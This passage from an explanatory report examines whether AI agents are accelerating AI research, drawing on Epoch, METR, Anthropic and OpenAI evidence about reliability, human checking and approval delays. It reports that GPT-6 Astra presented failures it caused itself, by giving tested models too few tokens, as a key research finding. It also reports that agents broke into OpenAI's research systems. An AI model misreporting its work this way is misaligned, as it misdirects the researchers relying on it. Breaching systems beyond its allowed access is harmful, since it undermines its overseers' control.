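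Some of the mistakes could spoil a research project. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that did this inside the improvement loop would misdirect its laboratory's research with an experiment that looked finished.

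*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of when a job is done.

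The best score rose by 17 points between October and November. If the two rounds are comparable, that is remarkable progress for a few weeks, yet Epoch still could not hand over any tasks. Compounding errors help to explain why. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten about 1 per cent of the time. If it meets each requirement 82 per cent of the time, it meets all ten 14 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it still meets all ten only 60 per cent of the time.

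Fable 5.1 did become reliable at one task, basic chart-making. Epoch had dropped it from the test because the model usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A laboratory's own tasks may also become reliable enough to automate one at a time, while its average scores rise smoothly.

Epoch's work differs from training frontier models, and its staff expect judgement and clear writing that much of AI engineering doesn't need. OpenAI's agents also work alongside researchers who can correct them. The test therefore doesn't contradict METR's finding of a faster pace, but it suggests that the speed-up comes from people working with unreliable agents, and that agents could not yet sustain it alone.

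### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI greatly speeds up research, public records should eventually show more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for a change of pace around the start of 2026 in finding software vulnerabilities, advancing mathematics and improving algorithms.

Reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. As with lines of code, though, the count rose more than the importance of what was counted. Serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones, and lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used grew only a little faster than before.

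An earlier paper found some acceleration in mathematics but described the evidence as weak. That assessment soon became outdated. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

None of the seven records of progress in algorithms showed clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, had gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, a 0.6 per cent speedup. Algorithms were the field closest to AI research, so this result is the hardest to reconcile with expectations of a fast takeoff.

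One of the seven records has since changed sharply. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work of multiplying two very large grids of numbers grows with their size. After 2010, people lowered the best known value six times, by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in autumn 2026 and proved that it can go no lower. That reduction was about 50 times the previous six combined. The flat record was evidently a poor guide to the next few months. But the exponent is established by mathematical proof, so its fall is weak evidence of whether practical programs like Stockfish will now improve faster.

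Public contests may also not reflect what happens inside AI companies. METR considers it quite plausible that companies are finding more efficient training methods at a growing rate and keeping them secret. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier AI development, so contest entrants may have weaker help than the company's own staff. This would reconcile METR's two studies, but it also makes the claim of rapid progress hard for outsiders to test.

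### Choosing, checking and approving

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what agents wrote in August was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Clark's forecast of a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 is for a system that needs no people.

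Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what to do next, showing them only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 above the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent. Since Anthropic picked moments at which people had gone wrong, the test can't show that the models generally have better judgement than people. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing which investigation to start.

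Checking may slow the loop more in the near term. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, checks the result, and does the job herself if the agent has failed. With a check that never makes a mistake, her speed-up depends on the agent's success rate and on how long checking takes:

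| Agent's success rate | Speed-up with a 30-minute check | Speed-up with a 10-minute check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 46% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 6.4 times |
| 99% | 5.7 times | 15 times |

OpenAI's rise from 23 to 46 per cent would save this researcher fairly little time, and a further rise from 46 to 90 per cent would save her far more. Above 90 per cent, she would spend most of her time checking the agent's work. If each check takes half an hour, she can never work more than six times as fast, however good the agent becomes.

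AI can take over some of the checking too. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai, which skilled engineers had missed. The review would still have missed the other two-thirds, and an agent that learns from such checks can't correct faults that they miss.

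Approval causes a different kind of delay, because it depends on what people consider safe. On 20 July 2026, after agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model. In the following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

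The restrictions delayed work on the strongest model without leaving the chips idle. A two-week pause adds about 8 per cent to a round of improvement that takes six months. If AI cut the rest of the round to two weeks, the same pause would double the round's length. As the other steps get faster, the speed of the loop depends more on how long people take to approve the next round, and on whether they keep the approval step at all.
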